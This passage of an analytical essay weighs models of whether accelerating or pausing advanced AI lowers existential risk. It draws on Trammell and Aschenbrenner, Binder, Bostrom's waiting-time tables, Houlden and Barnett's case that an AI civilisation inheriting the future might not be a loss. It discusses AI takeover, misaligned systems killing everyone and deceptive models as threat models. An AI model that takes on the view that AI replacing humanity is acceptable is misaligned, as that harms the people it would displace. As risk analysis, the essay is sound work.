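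Speed may also change the danger of each experiment. In the model, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time needed for the same progress but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). Total risk falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. A value above 1 would fit a world where hurried researchers skip checks, or where several new technologies arrive at once and interact in ways nobody has studied.

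A planner who responds to the danger can change this result. Once people are giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed would cut the risk of each step forward by about a third instead of doubling it. This result depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses protects against every laboratory in the city, so people give up less consumption in total if all the dangerous experiments happen in one year and monitoring is needed only then. But protective equipment in one laboratory doesn't make the others safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk, and they expect that other plausible models wouldn't show the same tendency.

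The abstract of a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025) makes a more careful claim. It says that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage from this version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains that if hurrying makes experiments more dangerous, growth can be too fast for safety, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

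Whether the world is below or above the safest rate depends on the size of the two risks. Suppose a dangerous period would last 100 years at today's pace, with a state risk of 0.1% a year, which contributes 0.1 to X. Suppose also that transition risk contributes 0.025 and that ζ is 2. Doubling the pace halves the contribution from state risk and doubles the one from transition risk, so X falls from 0.125 to its minimum of 0.1. But if transition risk contributes 0.4 at today's pace, the safest rate is half today's. A safest rate above zero may still be well below the present one, so 2PM, a business blog, is wrong to conclude from the paper that slowing technology usually makes civilisation less safe.

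### Governments that don't respond

The Kuznets curve also depends on governments responding sensibly to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if policy is bad enough for long enough, slowing technology may lower total risk. They cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over ten years could reduce the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

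That would be about $50 per person. Average world consumption is roughly $9,000 a year, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner value a year of life at about four times a year's consumption. For someone with 40 years left, removing a 0.1-point risk of death is therefore worth about $1,400, nearly 30 times the price. If the estimate is even roughly right, governments are failing to buy safety that is worth far more than its price to people alive today, even ignoring future generations. Making their citizens somewhat richer seems unlikely to make these governments act like the planner in the model.

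Rivalry between countries is one reason faster growth may not make extinction less likely. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first paper, points out that a government may build dangerous technology because it is afraid of being conquered, however rich its people are. A rich country can afford more weapons as well as more safety. This is a serious objection to applying the paper's model to AI, since fear of a rival is one of the main reasons people, including Cowen, give for building AI quickly.

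Another commenter in the same discussion asks why the graphs cover hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. At 2% growth, people are only 22% richer after a decade. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, very little of the extra willingness to pay for safety will have appeared by then. AI itself might make people rich enough to care much more about safety, but only after they had launched it and taken the transition risk.

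*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which critiques the earlier version of the paper and was written with Trammell's input, finds some common objections weak and others strong, and concludes that the paper shouldn't change people's views much. The 2024 version is better, especially on state risk, where the mathematics is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to decide which real dangers it describes.

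### Which risks AI brings

*AI acceleration*, a Substack essay, applies the paper to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risks. This is correct if the danger is a state risk. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18% over 20 years and 5% over five. If instead each step carries a 1% risk, the total is 9.6% on either schedule. And if researchers need time between steps to learn what went wrong in the last one, the faster schedule is more dangerous.

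The danger that people fear most from AI is probably a transition risk. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of one. Someone launches a system powerful enough to take control, and it either shares human goals or doesn't. Growiec and Prettner use p₃ for the probability that the AI's goals conflict with human survival from the start. Launching the system sooner does not make that conflict less likely.

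AI creates state risks too. Growiec and Prettner's p₄, the probability that goals begin well but later go wrong, becomes a state risk if each year of relying on AI systems brings another chance of it. There is also a state risk while criminals can use AI to design viruses, or while rival armies let machines decide within minutes whether to fire. These dangers last until somebody finds a defence. More advanced AI could end them sooner by providing one, though it might also give criminals and armies more dangerous tools.

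Speeding up AI alone is also clearly unbalanced acceleration, since courts and treaties would not speed up with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample therefore seems to describe an AI race better than their main theorem does.

But some safety research does depend on how advanced AI is. Researchers can't study how a model deceives its users until they have a model capable of deceiving them, and better models may be able to do much of the research. If all safety knowledge advanced with AI, building AI sooner would bring that knowledge sooner too, and speed would do no harm. Some of the work must still take time however good AI gets, if only because people have to check an AI's safety research on itself before they trust it. Even a small amount of such work could matter more than the benefit of getting past today's dangers sooner.

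### How much could AI reduce other dangers?

Delaying AI by a year means another year of any other dangers it would have removed. If other dangers pose a total risk of 0.1% a year, as in the simulation, the delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk if AI would remove them all at once, or 0.05 points if it would remove half. Natural disasters contribute little to this risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that they threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years.

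These numbers give speed a much weaker advantage than the theorem might suggest. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction at launch, and another year of research would lower this to 9.8%. Waiting then removes 0.2 points of transition risk and adds at most 0.1 points of state risk, so it makes extinction less likely. Hurrying would be safer only if the research achieved less than half as much or the other dangers were more than twice as large. (How long this stays true as the wait continues is a separate calculation.)

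*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that delaying AI tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of all other risks, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. It adds that AI might become more dangerous during the delay. A war could make developers careless, or computer hardware accumulated in the meantime could cause AI to advance suddenly once development resumed.

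AI could raise or lower the risk of engineered pandemics, perhaps the most important of the other dangers. Clancy suggests that advanced AI might lead to technologies that eliminate the threat of biological weapons. He also points out that making such weapons has traditionally required many specialist skills, and he cites a 2023 experiment in which people without those skills used language models as tutors. If AI helps attackers several years before it helps defenders, it will increase the risk that was supposed to justify building it quickly.

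### Clancy's numbers for biology

In his own model, Clancy compares the benefits of faster science with this danger. He assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe will jump once terrorists can engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones, and that faster science will make that happen sooner. He leaves out risks from AI itself, mainly because his report is about academic science and companies drive progress in AI.

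He takes his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, half superforecasters and half experts in the relevant subjects, debated and forecast such risks. The table gives each group's median probability that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
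| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Clancy finds that if civilisation is sure to survive, faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year, or 12 million at today's population. The forecasts imply far fewer deaths. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

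The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures count against faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Even Cowen's figure of 700 years is well above that threshold. On the superforecasters' figures, only someone who placed an extremely high value on the long-run future would oppose faster science. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' forecasts, but accepting them doesn't settle the question for a longtermist who values the future that highly.

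The result also depends on whether the dangerous period ends. If science will eventually bring the danger under control, Clancy thinks we may want to accelerate science to get through the period faster, which is also Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. In Clancy's example of how faster science could go wrong, the harm comes from speeding up the dangers but not the defences. A philanthropist makes scientific institutions more effective, and terrorists get engineered viruses a few years earlier. The grants don't affect the AI companies that will invent the defences, so these arrive on the original date. By the same logic, speeding up AI relative to biology would help against viruses if AI's defensive uses came first.

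### The danger of never building AI

Some longtermists go further and consider never developing advanced AI an existential catastrophe in itself. If people can't settle other star systems or master their own biology without AI, then a humanity that gave it up might live on Earth for another 100,000 years and still lose almost as much of the value in Bostrom's calculation as it would by going extinct.

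This argument holds only if AI is indispensable and the decision to forgo it is permanent. Other technology would keep advancing without AI. If natural disasters were the only threat, humanity would last at least 870,000 years on average, which leaves plenty of time to reverse the decision. The greater threat to a world without AI is the man-made state risk that AI might have ended. If that risk were 0.1% a year, a 1,000-year ban on AI would carry a 63% chance of catastrophe from other causes.

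*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on the Progress Forum, makes the general point that halting technology would not keep society as it is. But it says the dangers of stasis may be smaller or larger than those of progress, so a person can accept that stasis is dangerous and still want to stop AI.

The danger of never building AI is a reason against a temporary pause only to the extent that the pause might become permanent. If a one-year pause had one chance in 1,000 of never ending, and never having AI were as bad as extinction, the pause would add the equivalent of 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, about as much as the other dangers pose in a year. If the chance were one in 20, it would add the equivalent of five points, and few pauses could reduce risk by enough to justify that. One in 20 seems far too high for a one-year pause. A permanent ban would require every country capable of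 building AI to enforce it for centuries, even though any of them could gain by breaking it. Governments that find it hard to agree on a short pause are unlikely to manage that.

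## When is waiting worth it, and for how long?

In the last section's example, waiting a year before launching AI was safer because research cut the launch risk from 10% to 9.8%, while other dangers added at most 0.1 percentage points. The same choice comes up again a year later. If researchers keep removing 2% of the remaining launch risk every year, each year's gain is a little smaller than the last, while the other dangers stay the same. Waiting stops helping after about 37 years, when the launch risk is down to 4.7%.

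### A rule for when to stop waiting

That figure comes from a model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom describes as a minimalist way of trading the state risk of waiting against the transition risk of a launch. Let h be the yearly hazard rate from everything except AI, and let p(t) be the probability that launching AI at time t causes extinction. The model assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers, and that the future after it is so valuable that only the chance of reaching it matters. If humanity launches at time t, that chance is

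e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the probability of surviving the wait, and the second is the probability of surviving the launch. Waiting shrinks the first and raises the second. It is worthwhile as long as the second grows proportionally faster than the first shrinks, so the best time to launch is when

−p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) = h

Under this rule, humanity should wait until growth in the chance of a safe launch slows to h a year. If the launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate a, humanity should launch once the risk falls to p* = h/(a + h).

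In this formula, p* depends only on how fast research reduces the risk and how dangerous the rest of the world is. An AI that starts out more dangerous takes longer to reach p*, but p* stays the same. If there were no other dangers, h would be zero and it would be right to wait for as long as research kept reducing the risk. If the other dangers never go away, it is eventually right to launch even a very dangerous AI, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die of something else.

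### The same AI, two different answers

Suppose launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% of its value each year. With the 0.1% annual extinction hazard from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, p* is 0.94% and the best wait is 29 years.

Now suppose someone cares only about people who are already alive. Most of these people will die of heart disease, cancer and old age, so these threaten them more during the wait than extinction does. An average person has about 40 years left, which Bostrom converts into a constant hazard of 2.5% a year. With h at 2.5%, the best wait is about five months.

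| Length of wait | Launch risk | Chance that humanity comes through | Chance that a person alive today comes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 18% | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 92.1% | 72.4% |
| 29 years | 0.94% | 96.2% | 48.0% |
| 50 years | 0.10% | 95.0% | 28.6% |

The AI and the research are the same in both columns. Waiting 29 years removes four-fifths of the danger to humanity, but over half of the people alive today would die before the launch. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about timing if some take a person-affecting view and others take an impersonal one.

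The rule also suggests that frightened governments will launch too early. A government that thinks its enemies have a 1% chance of destroying it each year would set h at 1% and accept a launch risk of up to 8.7%, more than nine times what is best for humanity. Sharing safety techniques could then backfire. If a new technique lowered the launch risk from 10% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell below 1%.

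Binder's model leaves out the growth that humanity forgoes while it waits. The break-evens from Jones's model allow a rough correction. At an effective discount rate of 0.1%, they were 0.075 points for a year's delay with logarithmic utility and 0.011 points with γ = 2. Adding the first to the 0.1 points from other dangers shortens the best wait from 29 years to about 24, while adding the second shortens it to about 28. So growth affects a longtermist's timing somewhat, but much less than the speed of safety research does. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would be 79 years, and if it removed less than about 0.4%, waiting would not be worthwhile.

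### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out the person-affecting answer in detail. He says he had planned to analyze the impersonal view too, but left it out because the text was already too long. His results therefore do not revise *Astronomical Waste*, which answered a different question.

He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Without superintelligence, the average person lives another 40 years. With it, the treatments he hopes for raise that to about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. That holds for any risk below 97%. If AI's medical advances added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

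Few people have to choose between now and never, so most of the paper is about timing. A person's expected years of life, if the launch comes at time t, are

40 × (1 − e^(−0.025t)) + 1,400 × e^(−0.025t) × (1 − p(t))

The first term counts the years lived before the launch, and the second counts those after it. If m₀ is the death rate before the launch (2.5%) and m₁ is the rate after it (0.07%), it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(a + m₀). This is Binder's rule with a small correction for the value of the years before the launch. The table gives some of Bostrom's waiting times.

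| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right corner. A reader who recomputed the model found 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

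Long waits are most worthwhile when the risk is high and research is slow, but not very slow. If research is very fast, the danger is soon gone, so the wait is short. If it is very slow, people die faster than the launch gets safer, so it is better to accept the danger now. An average person should accept a launch risk of up to 69% if research removes 1% of the risk a year, but should wait for the risk to fall to 3.4% if research removes half of it each year.

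In this model, discounting the future makes it worth waiting longer, although it usually makes people less willing to wait for a benefit. Most of AI's benefit is extra life centuries from now, which discounting shrinks more than the years a failed launch would destroy, because those begin immediately. A 3% annual discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years for an AI with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and from nothing to 29 years for one with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year. The effect reverses if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. With the same 3% rate and a life twice as good, the 2.6-year wait disappears.

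Bostrom also allows for people who value their tenth century of life less than their first. This makes them only slightly more cautious. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 1.1 years and launch at a risk of about 18%.

The constant death rate of 2.5% is more questionable than any of these refinements. It implies that 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year of waiting, but only about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most people are young and very few of them will die in the next decade. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% in his formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years, or closer to ten after allowing for the aging of today's population. On this evidence, even someone who cares only about people now alive should often be willing to wait much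 longer than the table suggests.

People of different ages would also choose different dates. If death rates are constant, as Bostrom assumes, someone with ten years left to live should accept a 48% risk rather than wait, and someone with 60 years left should wait four years when the average person should wait eight months. Bostrom adds that poor or ill people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off has a reason to go faster.

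### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research probably advances unevenly. Bostrom expects it to go slowly until developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers have to guess what that system will be like. He expects progress to speed up once they can test the system in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. After a year or two, he expects progress to slow again as the easy discoveries run out.

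In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about three and a half months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. Under these assumptions, research removes 23% of the original risk in the five years before the system arrives, and 48% of the remainder in the first 1.3 years of a pause afterwards.

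If the system is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the average person should want a pause of about nine months once it exists. The launch then comes nearly six years from now, at a risk of 9.4%. But if the system could be available today, the same person would prefer that, and would then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. This is why Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to develop the system quickly and then be prepared to pause before deploying it.

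The advice to pause once the system exists should appeal to almost anyone, because a month of delay is worth more when researchers can examine the system itself. The advice to hurry until then depends on the person-affecting view. In the scenario above, hurrying brings the launch forward by about four and a half years and adds 1.1 percentage points of extinction risk from the launch. It avoids only 0.45 points of risk from other dangers, at 0.1% a year, so it makes extinction more likely overall. Under Binder's rule, someone who takes the impersonal view would keep the five years of preparation and then pause for about 20 years, until the launch risk had fallen to 4.7%.

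All the rates in this scenario are assumptions. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect a burst of progress once the system exists, but doesn't measure its size. The case for pausing depends on that burst. If research kept removing only 5% of the risk a year, the average person would, by the earlier formula, accept a launch risk of up to about 32%, and so would want a system with a 20% risk launched immediately.

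The length of the pause also depends on what happens to ordinary death rates around that time. If weaker AI helps criminals make viruses or sets off a war, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. If it produces treatments for ageing, the pause can be longer. Bostrom imagines a 90% slowdown in age-related decline, so that people would face the same risk of death during 50 years of safety research as they now face in under ten years. The person-affecting and impersonal answers would then be much closer, because they differ only while each person's risk of dying is much higher than humanity's risk of extinction.

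### What the critics say

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, first objects to the question Bostrom chose. Bostrom helped to found longtermism, but his new paper takes a person-affecting view that counts only people who are already alive. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom publish a case for acceleration and then disown it as a mere calculation. Bostrom had already answered a similar charge from readers on the forum LessWrong. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to study the parts one at a time.

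That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but a weaker one of its conclusions, which often omit the condition. For example, Bostrom writes that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence. But failed surgery kills one patient and leaves the patient's grandchildren alive, so the analogy is appropriate only if future generations don't count, and he doesn't add that condition.

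Haggstrom also argues that the calculation leaves out what living people want. He suspects that an ordinary person would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, one of the LessWrong critics, makes the related point that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting only their own years of life leaves out both wishes. Bostrom replies that love for children is a reason to launch later but love for parents is a reason to launch earlier, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis he postponed.

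The last part of this reply is a large concession. If living people care about the survival of humanity, a calculation of their interests should include that concern, even on a person-affecting view, and a small amount of it is enough to reverse the advice to hurry. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait then lengthens from eight months to 11 years, and people still expect to live for about 1,000 years. If they would give up half, every launch in Bostrom's first table of waiting times moves back by at least 28 years.

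The same commenter objected to the 97% threshold by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Killing 97% of people at once so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. If the footnote is right, this plan would be worthwhile by the same arithmetic, even though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

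Bostrom replied that the threshold only marks when life expectancy goes up, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. The simple model ignores how years of life are distributed, and his later models are more cautious. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the outcomes are the same. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, he noted, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

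The critic had a good answer. In the monstrous plan, 3% of humanity survives and can have descendants, while in the gamble on AI there is a 97% chance that nobody does. Anyone who gives future generations any weight should therefore think the gamble is worse. Bostrom is right that his more careful models would reject a 97% risk in most cases, but the comparison works equally well at 20%.

Haggstrom's remaining objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom generally holds that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. Consent is also difficult to apply because a delay imposes deaths on people who never agreed to wait. Still, a majority that chose to wait could change its mind a year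 later, which might not be possible after a launch.

### Pauses and learning in growth models

Houlden extends Jones's model to ask how long a social planner would pause AI. In this version, AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% extinction risk for each year it runs. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases Houlden tried, the pause made people slightly worse off, by around 0.4% of the value of the future. It helped, by at most 3.3%, only when extra consumption kept much of its value as people got richer, and then only if the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk.

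Houlden then let the planner choose how long to pause, with each year of pausing cutting the risk by 10% or 20%. Where pausing was worthwhile, the best pause was long. In one case it lasted five years and cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%. In another it lasted 13 years and cut the risk to 0.27%, and the planner then ran the AI for much longer than before.

In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. It had looked for local optima, pauses better than slightly shorter or longer ones, instead of comparing all possible lengths. The corrected code shows that some pause is best in more cases than first reported. Comparing all lengths matters because a short pause can do harm even when a long one would do good. Six months may bring too little safety to make up for the lost growth, while ten years may make AI safe enough to use for a century. So showing that the first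 few months of a pause wouldn't be worth it doesn't settle whether a longer pause would be.

In these models, the planner knows the risk and waits for it to fall. Waiting can also be valuable because it gives people time to learn how large the risk is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2023 paper by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, argues for adopting a risky technology slowly when its harm may be irreversible and society can learn about that harm over time.

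Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system would kill everyone, and that a year of study would detect half of all lethal systems without ever flagging a safe one. If the developer launches now, the risk is 10%. If the developer studies the system for a year and launches only if it passes, the overall risk is 5%, even though the study doesn't make the system any safer. The study has to come before the launch because extinction can't be undone. If a bad launch were reversible, it might be quicker to launch and see what happened.

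Bostrom adds tests of this kind to his model. His planner initially considers the risk equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and runs a new test each time research removes another fifth of the risk. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so the tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If the system is five years away and research removes 10% of the risk a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk, because the planner stops waiting for systems that keep passing.

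A fixed date is therefore a poor way to set the length of a pause. It is better for a developer to decide in advance which results would justify a launch. But as Bostrom points out, this works only if the people in charge would hold back after a bad result. The pressure to ignore one would be enormous.

### Does waiting make AI safer?

Every waiting time so far depends on the assumption that launch risk falls over time. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, and several of them would raise the risk.

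A pause could create a stockpile of computing power. Suppose developers can't train larger models during the pause, but the computing power they can afford doubles every year as chips improve. After three years, the first new model could use eight times as much computing power as the last one. Researchers would have had three more years to think, but they would have skipped the intermediate models that might have shown them what goes wrong as systems get stronger. The rest of society would also have missed the chance to adapt to those models. The jump would be smaller if investors bought fewer chips during the pause, which seems likely if nobody could use them to train larger models.

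Rivals are a more serious problem. Suppose a careful developer could launch today at a 10% risk, and a careless rival would launch at 20%. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, waiting six months lowers the careful developer's risk to 9.5%, which is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival launches in the meantime is below about 5%. If the careful developer already has the finished system and research goes as fast as in Bostrom's scenario, waiting six months lowers the risk to 6.6%, and is worthwhile unless the rival has more than a 25% chance of launching first. A late pause can therefore be worthwhile with much more competition than an early one.

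Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, since this needs no new law and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he judged that any lead was only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause on companies within its borders, though work may then move abroad or, if the rules exempt national security, into military projects with less outside scrutiny. An international agreement could prevent both shifts if countries could verify compliance, but it would make a pause more dangerous if some of them cheated.

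A critic in the LessWrong discussion replies that most of this list describes pauses that fail, since a pause that stopped progress in algorithms and computing power everywhere would leave no stockpile and no rival. This is correct, so the list gives no reason to reject a pause that works. But people can only choose to attempt a pause, and they have to allow for the chance that it will cover only the most careful developers.

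The list also includes dangers from existing AI. If models available before the pause help people make weapons, and stronger AI would have provided a defence, then waiting raises the hazard rate h as well as lowering p. If h were 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%, the 29-year wait in the first example would fall to 14 years, which is still far longer than a pause of a few months.

Evidence could in principle settle how much a pause lowers the probability of extinction, but that reduction is very hard to observe. A company that stops training for two weeks can report which faults it fixed and how its models did on tests before and after, but no test measures the probability of extinction. If the risk is 20% and research removes 10% of it a year, two weeks of research lower it by 0.08 percentage points. At the 70% rate that Bostrom assumes for the first months after a system is ready, they lower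 it by 0.9 points. The state risk, from two more weeks of exposure to other dangers, is about 0.004 points. Even the smaller reduction is twenty times that, so it would justify the pause, provided the company's researchers spent the time on safety and no careless rival gained from it.

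## Does it matter whether humans or AI systems inherit the future?

The long-run case for caution has assumed so far that if AI kills everyone, nothing of value comes afterwards. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, disputes this. His argument has four steps:

1. Bostrom's case for caution concerns disasters that end intelligent life on Earth, such as a huge asteroid impact. AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive, and they might build a civilisation and settle space. The loss would be eight billion lives, with the astronomical number of later lives still to come.
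2. Someone who expects an AI civilisation to be worth less must still show that delay changes the distant future permanently. If AI systems will end up in control anyway, delay only moves the date of the handover.
3. Nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years, and almost nobody would accept a catastrophic war because of benefits that someone had calculated for the next billion.
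4. The effects that people can predict, mainly better medicine and higher incomes for those now alive, should therefore decide the matter.

In an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suggests that many longtermists disagree with him because they care about preserving the human species, not just the people in it.

### What would an AI civilisation be worth?

Barnett reads Bostrom too narrowly. Even in 2003, Bostrom's idea of existential catastrophe included more than extinction. Whether a galaxy full of machines would count as one therefore depends on how good the machines' future would be. It would count if they achieved nothing worthwhile, but not if they lived as well as people would have.

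If an AI-run future is worth r times as much as a human-run one, a takeover loses 1 − r of the future's value. If r is 0.99, the loss is 1%, equivalent to losing 10,000 years out of a million. David Denkenberger, commenting on Barnett's post, points out that the astronomical loss disappears only if the two futures are equal in value to within one part in a billion.

This reply is incomplete, because r could also be above 1. Someone with no idea whether AI systems would do better or worse than people has to average over the possibilities, and the average might be very close to 1 even if r isn't very close to 1 in any of them. Barnett thinks something like this is plausible. To answer him, a defender of delay needs a reason to expect the AI-run future to be worse.

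The usual reason for thinking it matters is that AI systems might not be conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness, just as the chess computer Deep Blue didn't need to feel pleasure to win. They think the main reason to expect minds in the distant future to have any particular feature is that somebody then wants them to have it. People want happiness, so a human-run future would probably contain it. A superintelligence with other goals would have no reason to create happy beings, and might even remove consciousness from itself. They put the chance that a superintelligence will care about consciousness well below 50%, and the chance that it will care about happy experiences lower still.

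Barnett replies in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that consciousness is probably not so rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive creature that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, complex AI systems may have it even if no one intends it. An AI that only wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, much as a person enjoys a luxury watch. He also argues that AI systems trained on human writing are unlikely to have random goals, and that most people aren't trying to fill the universe with happiness either.

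The octopus is weak evidence about machine consciousness. At most it shows that evolution can produce consciousness in very different animals, all of which have bodies to feed and protect. Training may put different pressures on an AI. Even a conscious AI might not have a good life. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, imagines AI minds whose experiences last only as long as a task, or that are in agony until a person gives them positive feedback.

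Barnett's doubts about human motives are harder to answer. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that if humanity survives, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He thinks a very good future is a narrow target that people could miss even while living much better than they do now. If people would reach 10% of the best, an AI civilisation with a one-in-five chance of reaching 50%, and otherwise worth nothing, would be just as good on average. MacAskill himself counts a takeover by misaligned AI among the futures worth roughly zero, but expecting less of humanity still lowers the value an AI successor would have to achieve to match it.

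But an AI that kills everyone is unlikely to be a typical one. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay from the research group Forethought, expects AI systems to have better values than the average person, though with much more uncertainty, and warns that a takeover would be evidence of values far worse than expected. Suppose 95% of possible AI systems are decent and 5% care nothing for others. If a decent one has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and an uncaring one has a 50% chance, then an AI that did kill everyone would have a 96% chance of being uncaring. So the good behaviour of today's models, which Barnett cites, is weak evidence about the values of an AI that had killed everyone.

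This reasoning applies much less to a peaceful handover, in which people willingly leave more and more decisions to AI systems they have come to trust. Barnett's view is most plausible in that case. The reasoning also applies to people, because anyone who used AI to seize control of the world would probably have unusually bad values.

### Extinctions that leave no AI behind

Some disasters caused by AI would leave neither humans nor AI systems to inherit the future. Toby Tremlett, also commenting on Barnett's post, gives the example of terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can run without humans. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AI systems would stop.

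Such cases can matter even if they are a small minority. The break-even reduction in risk for a one-year delay was only 0.0001 percentage points in a future of a million years, so if one AI-caused extinction in a hundred would leave nothing behind, a delay that cut the total risk by 0.01 points would be enough. But the total risk has to be at least that large to begin with. Vasco Grilo, a commenter who broadly agrees with Barnett, puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. Removing all of that risk would not justify a year's delay if the future lasts a million years, though it would if the future lasts a billion.

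An asteroid that killed all humans might not leave the universe empty, though. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the cosmos if no civilisation from Earth does. If those civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than Bostrom's argument implies. The remaining loss would still be astronomical, but the contrast between AI and an asteroid is less sharp than Barnett makes it.

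### Is it only loyalty to our own species?

Barnett objects to what he calls "human species preservationism". Someone with this attitude would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to make human extinction one percentage point less likely, even though billions of people would die early. He considers this a form of discrimination by species. He thinks extinction would be terrible mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and he doesn't think that is far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

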